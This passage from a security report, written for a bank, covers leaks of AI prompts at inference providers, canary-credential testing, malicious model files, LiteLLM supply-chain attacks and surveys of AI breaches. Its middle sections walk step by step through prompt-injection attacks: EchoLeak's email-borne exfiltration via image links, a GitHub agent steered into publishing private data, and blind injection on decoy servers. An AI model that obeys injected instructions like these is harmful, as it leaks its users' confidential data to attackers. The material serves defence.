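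Dragos found that attackers were stealing data from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dates from mid-July. The largest involved about 200 AWS keys, which Dragos had sent to one provider in separate requests during a few short periods in late October. The attackers stole every request from those periods. The keys make up only about 0.01% of the study's prompts, so an average over the whole study would have hidden this loss. Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers also copied real customers' requests (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

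The attackers tried some of the keys within hours. They listed stored files and searched for more passwords. They also tried to switch on AI models at the account owner's expense and to add their own users to keep access. In all, they made tens of thousands of calls to AWS. One attacker apparently had access to two of the providers, because secrets Dragos had sent to both turned up together on one rented server. From 1 November, this attacker used ARTEX, an LLM-driven penetration-testing tool, to confirm that the stolen keys still worked.

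Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests at the provider's entry point. KBY Technologies points out that a retention setting could not have protected those requests, because the attacker would have copied them before it took effect. But the provider could also have logged all incoming requests, including rejected ones, and the attacker could have copied the log. In that case, the attacker would have had less to steal if the provider had stored nothing. Dragos hasn't named the provider, so outsiders can't check which explanation is right.

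In the other two breaches, the stolen requests included some that Dragos had marked ZDR. An attacker inside a provider's system can copy a prompt while the model is processing it, so the thefts don't prove that those providers broke their promise not to retain data.

### Resellers who read their customers' prompts

On one inference marketplace, each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. Dragos found sellers who offered models cheaply, logged the requests and read them. They seemed to be individuals on home internet connections, who opened the planted links in a browser and typed in the passwords by hand. One of them, on a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in to Dragos's test servers as the administrator.

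A customer could end up on this marketplace without choosing it. *Dragos* caught a router forwarding some of its traffic there without telling customers. The router's operator told the team that it had stopped. *Dragos* also found that some of the cheap capacity on such marketplaces runs on stolen keys (Cornelißen, 2026). A bank that buys there could be buying from thieves without knowing it, and could also be a victim of theft itself.

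### The laboratory that opened the links

The third finding is that, between July and October, a Chinese AI laboratory's systems fetched the secret links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". The settings clearly didn't keep the links private, but the higher share doesn't mean that the settings attracted attention, because the marked prompts may have taken different routes. The same program also fetched links from prompts that Dragos had sent to American companies reselling the laboratory's models.

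Moore's article did not name the laboratory, but Reuters identified it as MiniMax on 26 November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026). *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) describes an earlier email in which OpenRouter named MiniMax to paying customers. Someone had opened the links 40 to 130 hours after the requests. Three hosts (AtlasCloud, Novita and StreamLake) told OpenRouter that they had forwarded MiniMax requests to MiniMax. When the researcher ran the same test on other models at the same hosts, nobody opened the links, with one exception. This is good evidence that the problem lay with MiniMax rather than with the hosts' own systems.

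According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax explained on 24 November that a security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored the links in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax acknowledged that these requests included some that OpenRouter had identified as ZDR. It said it had switched the system off on the routes it had confirmed, deleted the stored links, and found no sign that prompts or answers had otherwise reached third parties.

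This explanation accounts for the delay, because a system that works from stored links can open them days later. It does not explain as easily what happened on Feishu, a workplace chat app. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted its link in a Feishu chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it had access to a stored copy. That person may have been an employee who found the link in the security logs while investigating Dragos's complaint. If so, the event shows that people could read the stored links, but not that MiniMax had kept whole prompts.

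Link scanning explains other evidence less easily. According to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), the link-opening stopped on 22 October, and researchers then saw attempts to download private code collections mentioned in prompts to MiniMax. They also noticed unusual traffic from the Moscow region connected with the links, but could not confirm that anyone there had opened them. MiniMax did not comment on the code downloads or the Feishu chat.

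Like MiniMax, a big American provider has returned to a link in a prompt. Cornelißen reports that it fetched a secret link more than two months after Dragos had included it in a single request to the provider's search service. A search service has a legitimate reason to open links while answering a request, but that reason doesn't apply two months later.

### What OpenRouter and the providers did

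On 22 November, OpenRouter announced it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints. Some of these withdrawals were precautionary, so fewer than 125 endpoints failed a test. OpenRouter said the research showed no breach of its own systems. It is adapting Dragos's method to run its own regular checks and is examining network routes for undisclosed forwarding. Endpoints must pass validation to regain ZDR status.

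Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named its three providers, and the two groups may differ. Several companies have published their own notices, which Cornelißen compares.

| Company | What it disclosed | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent published an access token by mistake; someone used it to download stored samples of prompts and search them for credentials | Three models, mainly on four days between 24 June and 14 July |
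| Phala | An attacker could read requests on a server that lacked its full protections | One DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, 21 October to 8 November |
| Novita | A routing error sent more requests to MiniMax than customers had agreed to | Some MiniMax requests; no dates given |

These notices support Dragos's general finding that prompts were leaking but don't confirm every detail of its account. Together AI has since made ZDR the default for new accounts. Atlas Cloud stopped sending traffic to MiniMax and told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three MiniMax models as exposed.

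### Notion's discovery about Fireworks AI

A theft at another provider revealed a broken retention promise without any planted credentials. Notion, which makes note and document software, used Fireworks AI to run open models and to classify chats for its Insights feature. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* that on 23 October attackers broke into a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines, and that they reached those machines the next day. They took secrets, datasets and parts of model weights belonging to some of Fireworks' customers.

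According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks at first reported that the attackers had accessed only a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems on 3 November and deleted its data at Fireworks the next day. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the attackers might have accessed customer data, and two days later it confirmed which data they had taken, including chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Most of the chats weren't labelled with who had written them or where, but a customer's name or password typed into a chat would still be in the text. Gonzales (2026), in *Notion Breach Fallout*, reports that Notion later disclosed that API keys for other companies' services had also been exposed.

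Fireworks had promised in its contract not to retain Notion's data, but Notion learned during the investigation that Fireworks had kept data from the endpoints Notion used. This is stronger evidence of a broken ZDR promise than the thefts at Dragos's three unnamed providers, because attackers can't take old transcripts from a company that has deleted them. Notion saw no sign of trouble until the thieves had the data, which shows that a customer may learn of a broken promise only after a theft.

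### What an unused credential doesn't prove

A used credential is strong evidence that a prompt leaked, but an unused one is weak evidence that it didn't. Suppose a thief copies 1% of a provider's prompts and tries 10% of the keys in them. Each canary then has a 0.1% chance of raising the alarm. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of n canaries does so is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

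That is about 10% for 100 canaries, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. Real thefts aren't spread so evenly. The largest one Dragos found happened during a few short periods in late October, and a test that sent all its prompts on one day in September could easily have missed it.

Different readers also respond to different bait. In the MiniMax tests, nobody used the planted AWS keys, so a study that relied only on keys would have found nothing there. A thief who wants business secrets may ignore every credential, and one who has read about Dragos may avoid AWS keys. Three is therefore a minimum count of breached providers. The results don't show what share of the industry is leaking, because Dragos tested widely used services rather than a random sample.

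### Running the test on the bank's own traffic

Moore recommends that companies plant canaries in their own prompts and treat any use of one as an incident. The bank could do this for its assistant as follows:

1. Create keys for empty accounts, passwords for a decoy server and links to a web server that only the bank controls. Each should be random and appear in one prompt only.
2. Write invented complaints and internal notes that contain them, and record the time, model, provider, router and privacy settings for each.
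3. Send them through the same gateway as real prompts, at random times over several months, with web search and other tools switched off so that the model has no reason to open a link.
4. Exempt them from redaction, which would otherwise remove the bait.
5. Send an alert to the security team whenever anyone uses a key or opens a link.

At the $4 per million tokens assumed earlier, 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens each would cost $2. Most of the work is making sure that the bank's own software doesn't trigger the canaries, since a security scanner that opens links in the bank's logs would look just like a leak. The bank can check for this by keeping some canaries in its logs that it never sends to a provider.

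| Canaries that someone uses | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| Some that the bank stored but never sent | The bank's own systems |
| Only those sent directly to the provider, or those sent by both routes | The provider and its subcontractors |
| Only those sent through the router | The router and any company between it and the provider |

With only one or two alarms, such a pattern could be a coincidence, so the bank should repeat the test before it accuses anyone. It should also compare prompts sent with and without ZDR. OpenRouter lets customers require ZDR endpoints for each request and exclude providers that may store data, but it allows those providers by default, even for customers who opt out of training. Dragos advises customers to choose the providers behind a router themselves and to check that privacy settings actually change where requests go.

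Canaries can reveal a theft, but the bank can't get the stolen prompts back. Formally verified systems like Kang's could prevent some of these leaks, but they can't yet run large models. Until they can, leaving real passwords and private links out of prompts is the simplest way to limit the damage.

### Planting records at a fraud-scoring company

If the bank buys fraud scores, it can plant invented payments instead of prompts. It could create a cardholder with an email address and phone number used nowhere else, and send that person's payment records to only one supplier. Any message to that address would suggest someone had read the record. Because the bank issues cards, it could also include a genuine card number with a spending limit of zero, then watch for attempts to charge it.

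These cards should be separate from the test cards the bank uses to check whether scores have changed, because a thief's attempted purchases would alter a card's history. The bank also has to keep the invented payments out of its fraud statistics and the data it uses to retrain its own model.

The method works less well when the bank protects its data properly. If the bank replaces card numbers with random codes and sends no contact details, a thief has no card to charge and no one to contact. A row of 87 calculated features gives a thief even less to use. Planted records would then be unlikely to reveal a theft, and the bank would have to rely on contractual rights to inspect the supplier. They also won't reveal a supplier that quietly keeps the records or trains its own models on them, because neither involves sending an email or charging a card.

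## Case reports of breaches in serving software and business assistants

When someone uses a canary credential, the bank learns that a prompt leaked but not how the thief got in. Breach reports often explain how, and most describe ordinary software failures, such as a default password, an unrevoked key or a program that ran whatever it received. These failures can affect a fraud scorer as easily as an LLM, because both depend on model files, shared code and credentials.

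### Model files that contain hidden code

The simple fraud formula used earlier has four numbers: 0.004, 1.2, 0.8 and −3. A file could store just those numbers, but Python programs often save models with pickle, a format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. For this formula, the instructions might be:

1. Find the software component for linear models.
2. Use it to create an empty model.
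3. Set the model's numbers to 0.004, 1.2, 0.8 and −3.

Pickle doesn't normally restrict which functions a file's instructions can call, so an attacker can insert an instruction to run an operating-system command. The server runs that command when it loads the file, and the model may work normally afterwards.

Scikit-learn, a popular library for classical models, saves them with pickle or a variant called joblib. PyTorch, which many LLM developers use, puts pickle data inside a ZIP archive. A saved fraud-detection model can therefore carry the same hidden code as a saved LLM.

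In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) scanned 705,991 models from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and found 91 malicious ones, or about one in 7,800. Of these, 76 used pickle or a variant, and 15 used a feature of the Keras library that lets a model include custom code. Ten came from one account and opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can run commands on the victim's machine. Some of the malicious files were researchers' proofs of concept that did no direct harm.

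A newer scan also found few real attacks. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) examined 145,000 models uploaded to three sites in spring 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, but describe only two as real-world malware. One was disguised as an LLM that should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but its file was 10.2 kilobytes and held a single command, which opened a reverse shell. It was downloaded 108 times in three days, and none of the site's scanners flagged it.

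Seven of the 41 files were in joblib format and one was a scikit-learn model, so attackers, or at least people testing attacks, don't limit themselves to LLMs. In 19 of the files, the hidden code ran only when someone used the model, so a bank that tested only whether files loaded safely would have missed it.

### Safer formats, scanners and signatures

Some formats store only numbers, or numbers and a fixed set of calculations.

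| Format | Typical contents | Can it carry hidden code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, joblib | Scikit-learn and PyTorch models | Yes |
| Keras and TensorFlow formats | Neural networks | Sometimes, through custom code or file operations |
| NumPy files | Tables of numbers | Yes, if they contain pickled objects and the loader accepts them |
| ONNX | Classical models and neural networks | No known way in 2024 |
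| Safetensors | Weights of neural networks | No known way in 2024 |

Zhao and colleagues rated NumPy files as safe, but Ali and Case found four malicious ones. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports previously unknown flaws that could let an attacker run code despite the secure settings that frameworks advertised. It concludes that no file format can guarantee safe loading. A simple format still removes the easiest attack, and the bank could use one to store its fraud model's thresholds and final values. Before switching, it should check that the converted model gives the same scores.

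Many developers still use pickle. *DITTO* (2026) found it in 9.3% of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026.

Most scanners search a file for the names of dangerous functions. Attackers can evade them by using an unlisted function with the same effect or by compressing the file in a way the scanners can't read. Four existing scanners caught between 12 and 38 of the 41 malicious files. ModelShield, the detector that Ali and Case built, caught all 41, but only because they used its detections to define the set. A fairer test used 10,000 models, of which the existing scanners together flagged 565. Manual checks confirmed eight of those as malicious, and ModelShield caught five of the eight.

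ModelShield loads and runs each model in isolation and monitors the system calls the model makes. This typically takes about 12 seconds. In another test, it raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files but missed 37 of 84 that the test's creators had labelled malicious. Most of the 37 did nothing harmful when they ran. One, for example, only printed a message. Others needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked. An attacker who writes code to run only on the bank's own systems could probably evade this kind of detector too.

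Developers also use models that scanners have flagged. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes a search of public code for 16,977 flagged models, which found references to 3,757 of them (22%). Many of these models may be harmless, since only eight of the 565 flags in the smaller test were correct. More worryingly, none of the common coding patterns identified in the paper checked where a model came from.

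Signing provides such a check. After training the fraud model, the bank computes the file's fingerprint and signs it with a private key. The scoring server refuses to load any file without a valid signature, so an intruder can't swap the model while it moves from training to production. A signature on a downloaded LLM confirms who published the file, but the publisher could still have put hidden code in it. The bank should test such a file on a machine with no credentials or internet access.

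### A flaw that developers copied between LLM servers

Large models often run on several processors, which exchange messages over a network. In 2024, the security company Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack accepted messages in Python's pickle format over connections that required no login. Anyone who could reach such a connection could send a message that ran code on the server.

Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces nearly identical flaws in several other LLM servers to code that developers had copied from one project to another, sometimes line for line. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a comment that its code was adapted from vLLM, and Modular borrowed from both for its server.

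| Software | Response |
|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a text format for data, in October 2024 |
| vLLM | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default in May 2025 |
| Nvidia TensorRT-LLM | Began checking in May 2025 that each message came from a holder of a secret key |
| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with another data format in June 2025 |
| SGLang | Had only incomplete fixes when Oligo published its findings |
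| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve, a research system | Had no fix when Oligo published its findings |

Replacing pickle removes the cause. Nvidia's fix keeps strangers out, but an intruder who gets the secret key could still send harmful messages.

Oligo Security found thousands of connections open to the internet that used the same messaging library, ZeroMQ. Some clearly belonged to inference servers, but many other programs use ZeroMQ, so the number of vulnerable LLM servers could be much smaller. Oligo demonstrated attacks but reported no thefts through this flaw. In the NEAR AI breach of November 2026, however, an attacker exploited another SGLang function that could run incoming data as code.

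These cases support keeping internal connections on a private network and requiring a login even there. They also show why the bank needs a list of the software it runs and the projects that software borrows code from. Even if the bank had updated vLLM after the May 2025 fix, a different server could still have had the flaw. The bank's fraud scorer could have a similar flaw if it accepted pickled payment records, but it doesn't need to, because JSON can carry the 87 features.

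### Why one gateway holds so many keys

LiteLLM is open-source software that companies install to run their own router. To forward requests, it needs a working key for every provider, and it may also hold cloud permissions and connections to internal tools. If 20 of the bank's applications each used three providers, a shared router would replace 60 keys in 20 places with three keys in one place. Anyone who broke into the router could then take all three keys and read every application's prompts.

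Red Canary's *Threats to AI infrastructure* recommends a central gateway such as LiteLLM so that a security team can issue keys and monitor prompts in one place. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* warns that a single break-in exposes every service behind the gateway. A gateway is probably still the better choice if the bank guards it as carefully as its payment systems, but many companies don't guard theirs at all. In a Wiz scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the internet, 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no login (Shriki, 2026, *Off Guard*).

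Wiz also found two flaws in LiteLLM itself. One was in the part that connects to tools through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for linking LLMs to other software. When a caller's credential failed the check, the gateway treated the caller as a user with no restrictions. The other flaw let someone with access run code on the server through a feature for writing custom safety filters. Companies that let only their own applications reach the gateway were much less exposed to both flaws.

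### Two malicious releases of LiteLLM in 2026

Attackers also got into LiteLLM's release process and, on 24 March 2026, published two malicious versions on PyPI, the public registry from which Python programmers install software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they probably got the necessary credentials through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when building its software. The malicious versions searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's.

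PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in 2 hours and 32 minutes, whereas LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's longer period is more plausible, because at the usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would produce only about 68,000 downloads, even if every one were malicious. The same attack hit telnyx, a package for a telephone and messaging service. A team that builds only fraud models could be just as exposed through the packages it installs.

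LiteLLM replaced its credentials, rebuilt its release system and began signing its container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. In October, an attacker got in another way, using a master key. Wang (2026) explains in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that the company had accidentally published the key in a public code repository in May. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that LiteLLM noticed the exposure and removed the file but didn't revoke the key. The attacker used the key to reach an internal tool for running AI agents, and took an access token there that gave control of LiteLLM's code repositories.

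On 21 October, LiteLLM's own release system published a malicious version that stole cloud credentials, developers' secrets and keys for AI providers, according to Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026). The attacker also compromised LiteLLM's official container images, which had been safe in March because they used fixed versions of other packages. A signature gives customers little protection when an attacker controls the system that produces official releases.

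### How many companies lost data

Martin cites Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads in October. Automated systems often download the same package many times a day, so neither that figure nor PyPI's 119,000 measures the number of victims.

Estimates based on the stolen data may also be unreliable. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that the security company Hudson Rock found an archive of 433,909 files from the March attack. The archive included 118,829 sets of data from machines that build and test software, linked to 2,488 business domains. Another company, CloudSEK, estimated that the attack may have exposed 434,000 build pipelines, but this number is so close to the number of files that it may well be a file count. The text of CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations* describes the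 companies only as potentially compromised, although the headline says they were affected.

### Waiting before installing an update

Two simple measures would have protected most companies from both releases. The first is a lock file, which records the exact version and fingerprint of every package so that new releases aren't installed automatically. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations used the latest version. The second is to wait a few days before installing a new release. PyPI removed the March versions within three hours, and the October version was available there for about two hours, so a three-day delay would have been more than enough.

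Wiz urges companies to patch AI software immediately, because attackers start exploiting flaws as soon as a fix appears in public code. The bank can follow this advice and still delay routine updates if it exempts security fixes from the delay. PyPI notes that two common update tools already make this exception. The bank should still test an urgent fix on a machine without real credentials.

### Stolen access to paid models

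In October, within about four and a half hours of the malicious release, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models each account could use. A thief can use these models at the victim's expense or sell the access. Security researchers call both LLMjacking.

At the earlier prices, the bank's assistant costs about $120 a day for 30 million tokens. A thief who used a billion tokens a day would add $4,000 a day. A $300 daily spending limit on the key would cap the extra cost at $180 a day. But the assistant would stop working once spending reached the limit, so the bank also needs an alert set well below it. A separate key for each application would keep the other applications running and show which key the thief had.

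### What attackers tried on decoy servers

For 90 days, Wiz ran decoy servers that imitated LiteLLM and other AI software, including tools for building agents. Attackers exploited the MCP login flaw that Wiz had found and a LiteLLM feature that tests a new tool connection by running a command. One attacker's command installed cryptocurrency mining software, then returned a normal reply so that the test appeared to succeed.

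Others tried prompt injection on agents whose answers they couldn't see. They tried to get the agent to look up an internet address they controlled, which would confirm that the agent had run their command. Wiz recorded the resulting commands but not the prompts, so its example of such a prompt is a reconstruction.

Some attackers clearly knew the software. They read LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory, where an ordinary disk search would not find it. They also queried the gateway to find out which model it was using, which would help them decide whether to steal the key or use the model at the owner's expense. One hid mining software in a folder with the same name as the settings folder of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

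The study is good evidence of the methods attackers use, but Wiz gives no totals or rates, so the study can't show how soon an exposed server would be attacked. Decoys also attract people who scan the whole internet for easy targets. Someone who wanted a particular bank's customer data would have no reason to attack a decoy. Wiz recommends watching for unusual behaviour on the server, such as an AI program opening a command shell, because this can reveal an intruder however they got in.

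### Assistants that exposed company data

To exploit EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that the company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, an attacker needed only an email. The attack worked in four steps:

1. The attacker sent an employee an email with instructions worded as if for the human reader, which got them past Microsoft's filter.
2. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, retrieval put the email into the same prompt as internal documents.
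3. The instructions made Copilot add an image to its answer, with confidential text from the prompt in the image's web address.
4. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the text to the attacker by way of a Microsoft service that the browser trusted.

The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers. Permission checks would not have helped, because the employee was allowed to read all the documents. The bank's assistant could prevent this kind of leak by never automatically loading images or links from outside addresses, and by keeping outsiders' messages separate from internal files.

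An agent with a broad credential can leak more than the contents of one conversation. Red Canary describes an attack on agents connected to GitHub, a site for storing code, which the company Invariant Labs demonstrated in 2025. An attacker posts a malicious request in a public project. When a developer asks the agent to look at the project's open requests, the agent follows the attacker's instructions, copies information from private projects and publishes it in the public one. The demonstration exposed salary information. The attack worked because a single access token covered all of the developer's projects, and a token limited to the public project would have prevented the agent from reading the private ones.

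In early 2026, Microsoft acknowledged a Copilot fault that involved no attacker. Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, even though company policy excluded labelled messages. Microsoft traced the fault to a coding error and began releasing a fix in February. It said nobody had gained access to information they weren't already allowed to see. But a company may label messages to keep them out of an AI system, and that protection failed without warning users. The bank can test such a restriction by putting an invented word in a labelled email and regularly asking the assistant about it.

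### What published cases leave out

Researchers found and disclosed ShadowMQ, EchoLeak and the GitHub attack without reporting any victims. LiteLLM's breaches became known partly because its code and releases are public, and PyPI received 13 reports from users in March. A similar breach at a company that sells fraud scores from closed software might never become known to outsiders.

None of these reports describes a breach of a fraud scorer. This is only weak evidence that fraud scorers are safer, because a bank would probably report such a breach as an ordinary data theft, or notice only higher fraud losses. Oligo, Wiz, Socket and Red Canary sell security products or services, so they have a reason to publicise the kinds of attack that those products or services detect. Companies rarely publish a report when a control works, so we can't tell from the number of breaches which control prevents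 the most harm.

### Which controls would have helped

The cases are more useful for checking whether a control would have interrupted a known attack.

| Control | Would have stopped or limited | Would not have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Login on every service, with no default keys | Access to unprotected LiteLLM gateways; ShadowMQ | Malicious LiteLLM releases |
| Private network for internal services | ShadowMQ; most attacks seen on Wiz's decoys | Malicious software that the bank installs itself |
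| Fixed versions and delayed updates | Both malicious LiteLLM releases | ShadowMQ, which was in ordinary releases |
| Narrow credentials with spending limits | The GitHub leak; LLMjacking | EchoLeak |
| Outbound traffic only to approved addresses | Reverse shells; the theft of secrets in March | EchoLeak, which used a trusted Microsoft service |

Outbound restrictions are easiest to apply to the fraud model. Its server exchanges data only with the bank's own systems, so the bank can block all its internet connections. The LLM gateway has to reach its providers, but the bank can limit it to their exact addresses. The machines that build and test software need similar limits, because in March they were among the main places where attackers found secrets.

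## What surveys of companies and of the research literature report

Surveys give a rough idea of how common breaches of AI systems are, although respondents often don't know how an attack worked.

### Early surveys of practitioners

Before LLMs were common in business, a Microsoft team interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations about their machine-learning models. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost nine in ten lacked the right tools to secure their models. It first gives the figure as 25 of 28, but the detailed results give 22 of 25 because three government bodies didn't answer the question satisfactorily. The sample included many security companies and no start-ups, so businesses in general were probably no better prepared.

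The interviewers also asked which single attack would harm each organisation most. Ten chose poisoning (tampering with training data), six chose model extraction, and two chose altered inputs like those in evasion attacks. Nobody chose software dependencies, which attackers used to reach LiteLLM's users in 2026. One security analyst was more worried about phishing and malware, and thought attacks on models looked "futuristic".

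*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 139 practitioners about the attacks they had experienced. The researchers worked at universities, a research centre and the company QuantPi. Twenty-four participants (17.3%) reported that someone had got around one of their AI systems, but their descriptions showed that few of these cases were attacks on a model.

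| What the respondent described | Replies |
|---|---|
| An attack on the machine learning itself | 5 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another security incident, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Three of the five attacks were evasion and two were poisoning. Two of the evasion cases involved self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In one poisoning case, workers who feared losing their jobs to automation had stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. Some of the vague replies may have been about real attacks on models, but a survey with only the yes-or-no question could still have greatly overstated the number of attacks.

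### IBM's survey of breached companies

The largest recent survey is IBM's annual study of what data breaches cost. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried out the 2025 edition, and IBM, which sells security products, sponsored and analysed it. The two worked together again on the 2026 edition, which, according to Cybersecurity Dive, covers 602 organisations in 16 countries that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026.

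More than 20% of the organisations surveyed in IBM (2026), all of which had suffered a breach, reported one that targeted AI models or applications, up from 13% a year earlier (IBM (2025)). Chance alone would rarely produce a rise that large in random samples of 600, but companies may have had more AI systems to attack. The percentage doesn't apply to companies in general. If 10% of all companies had a breach in a given year, for example, only about 2% would have had one that targeted AI.

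Attackers mostly got in through the systems around the model. IBM's Japanese announcement of the results, *「2026年データ侵害のコストに関する調査レポート」日本語版を公開* (2026), attributes 27% of the AI breaches to compromised interfaces, applications and plug-ins, and another 27% to badly configured cloud services. Joos (2026), in *92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, gives a lower figure for these routes, about one in five. Joos also reports that it made almost no difference whether a company used an open-source or a proprietary model.

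The 92% in Joos's title is hard to interpret without knowing how many other companies lacked such controls. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* reports that only 40% of all the breached organisations applied access controls to AI models and data. If the two figures use the same definitions, they imply roughly the following split.

| | Organisations | With an AI breach | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
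| Without adequate access controls | 361 | 110 | 30% |
| With access controls | 241 | 10 | 4% |

The difference is large, but access controls may not account for all of it. Companies that restrict access probably take other precautions, and a company that has just had a breach is more likely to call its controls inadequate. Emerging Europe notes that IBM's analysis doesn't establish causes.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) also gives an average cost of $6 million for breaches by model inversion. The 2022 survey is a reason to treat that label with care. Respondents might use it for any theft of training data, so the figure is weak evidence that criminals are reconstructing data from models' answers, as Fredrikson's team did with faces.

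### Staff who use AI without approval

Shadow AI is employees' use of AI tools that their company hasn't approved. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 43% of security incidents in the 2026 study involved shadow AI, more than double the previous year's share. More than two-thirds of the organisations had no governance process to limit it. In the 2025 edition, only 34% of the organisations with an AI policy regularly checked for unapproved tools.

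Shadow AI can be involved in an incident without having caused it. Companies that never check for unapproved tools have little to report, so a rise in the percentage could come partly from better detection.

Surveys of managers can't show how often staff paste confidential text such as Keller's complaint into these tools, because managers don't see the prompts. Conversation records are better evidence. Zhou and colleagues cite an analysis of real conversations in which users often disclosed personal and sensitive information to chatbots, although they weren't necessarily at work. The bank could get its own rough measure by counting connections from office computers to chatbot services it hasn't approved.

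### Records of installed software

Usage records, unlike survey answers, don't depend on what a respondent knows or admits. Wiz found self-hosted AI software in 90% of cloud environments, AI services managed by a cloud company in 81%, and self-hosted models in 63%. At least 44% must have had both of the last two, because 81% and 63% add up to 144%. Many companies therefore need to secure both a model on servers they control and a model that someone else runs.

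These records show what companies have installed but not what they use it for. A forgotten trial may count the same as a system that handles every payment. Wiz also sells tools for finding such software, so it benefits if customers think they have a lot of it. The records can't be combined with IBM's answers to estimate how many installations lack access controls, because the two samples differ.

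### The argument that real attackers guess

Researchers often assume in evasion experiments that the attacker can calculate a gradient. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that actual attackers rarely calculate one because simpler methods work. The team included employees of Meta, Norton and the AI security company Robust Intelligence.

Their main evidence comes from a security company's phishing detector, which examines images of web pages. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about 9,174 pages. The researchers looked through about 4,600 of them until they found 100 that might have been deliberate attempts at evasion. The most common tricks were changing the style of a company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). None of these tricks requires knowledge of the model. The researchers also searched a database of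 more than 1,600 AI incidents and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

Business systems also contain more than a model. Facebook's defence against spam checks first for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual behaviour, and only then checks the content itself. A blocked spammer can't tell which layer blocked them, so they learn little about what to change in the next attempt. The bank's combination of a fraud score, business rules and human analysts has a similar effect.

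Researchers often measure the effort of an attack by counting queries, which can be misleading because the count leaves out time. In a 2021 competition to evade phishing detectors, the winning pair used 320 queries but submitted their last entry on day 42. A lone contestant used 608 queries but had finished by day 12. A criminal would probably prefer the faster approach.

The phishing study, however, examined only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed very successful attacks, which make the detector confident that a page is harmless. The researchers acknowledge that it is extremely difficult to tell from a page how someone made it. In a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

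### Evidence since 2022

A second survey by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners what access outsiders had to their systems. Only 4.1% reported the access needed for a white-box evasion attack, while 34.6% reported enough for a black-box attack. The survey also compared the number of queries companies allowed with the number published attacks needed.

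| Queries | Practitioners who allowed this many | Black-box evasion papers that needed this many | Model extraction papers that needed this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

The remaining 19.1% didn't answer. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would have been possible against roughly a quarter of the systems. Limits below 100 would rule out most published attacks, but not the simplest ones. For example, copying a logistic regression with 87 features takes only 88 queries if the interface returns probabilities. The answers are self-reported, and only 4.8% of the participants' companies were in finance or insurance.

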